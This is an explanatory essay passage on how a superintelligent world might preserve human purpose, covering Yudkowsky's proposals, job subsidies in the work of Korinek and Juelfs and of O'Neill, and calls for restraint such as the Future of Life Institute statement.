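Another possibility is to build a superintelligence that deliberately leaves some things for people to do. In *Amputation of Destiny* (2008), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky criticizes two fictional worlds in which powerful beings overshadow the human characters. In C. S. Lewis's Narnia stories, the lion Aslan does so much of the important work that the children become hangers-on. In Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, vast artificial Minds look after a rich and peaceful society in which humans hardly matter. Yudkowsky thinks beings with human emotions shouldn't have to compete on equal terms with superintelligences. In his view, either the superintelligences should stay out of the competition, or the smaller minds should have emotions that let them accept being overshadowed.

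Yudkowsky's *Free to Optimize* (2009) suggests how a superintelligence could help people while leaving them to improve their own lives. It could give them a world with better rules that are stable enough for them to understand, much as courts follow precedent partly so that people can predict the law and make plans. Yudkowsky offers this as a simple solution that may not be the best one.

Such a system might prevent cancer but leave roof repair to people. A woman whose roof leaked would need a roofer, who could be proud of his skill and of keeping her dry. He might also gain status in the town, and if his family needed the money, he could provide for them. This could protect all four sources of self-esteem without giving up the most important cures.

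The roofer would know that the system could mend the roof in a second, and Cordasco and Véliz think such knowledge would spoil the janitor's pride. But nobody has singled the roofer out for help. The same rules apply to everyone, and he might come to think of them as people think of the weather.

Leaving serious needs unmet would be harder to defend. If a child fell into a river, it would be monstrous for the system to let her drown so that a passer-by had a chance to be brave. Better rules might ensure that children never drowned, but then nobody could save one. Yudkowsky's proposal could preserve the work of roofers and bakers much more easily than that of surgeons.

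### Paying people to work

Governments could also subsidise jobs that the market would no longer support. In *Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work* (2022), the economists Anton Korinek and Megan Juelfs argue that, as machines drove wages down, a planner seeking to maximise total welfare would phase out work gradually, starting with people who produce little and don't enjoy their jobs. Others could keep working for structure and purpose. Subsidies would make sense if work also benefited other people, for example through social connections or political stability, or if workers underestimated how much good it did them.

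Suppose an hour of a shop assistant's work is worth $6 to her employer, but she won't work for less than $8. If her neighbours gain $3 from having someone in the shop who knows them, the hour is worth $9 in all, so a $2 subsidy is worthwhile. If a machine then makes an hour of her work worth only 50 cents to her employer, the government has to pay $7.50 for the same $3 benefit, and the subsidy is no longer worthwhile. Korinek and Juelfs conclude that in the long run society should find other ways to provide what people now get from work.

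O'Neill and colleagues prefer guaranteed jobs to a basic income, which they fear could leave a "meaning vacuum". They would use the gains from AI to pay for work that markets undervalue, such as mental health support, teaching and restoring the environment. As long as people did this work better than machines, they would both provide for their families and do some further good. If a machine could do the work better, a subsidized job would only let people provide for their families, and only if their families needed the wage.

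### Restraint for other reasons

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risks, published the *Statement on Superintelligence*. It lists human economic obsolescence among its concerns about superintelligence, along with loss of freedom and extinction. The signatories call for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. A system could meet the scientific condition and still make everyone obsolete, but the public could withhold its support if people wanted to go on being needed.

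Companies have also held models back for reasons unrelated to purpose. Before releasing GPT-4 in March 2023, OpenAI spent six months making it safer and better aligned, meaning more reliable at doing what its developers intended. A company can evidently wait for a while despite competition, though six months of work on one model is far from the halt that Cordasco and Véliz call infeasible. Nobody has a test for whether people are ready to live without being needed, whereas engineers can at least test whether a model has become safer.
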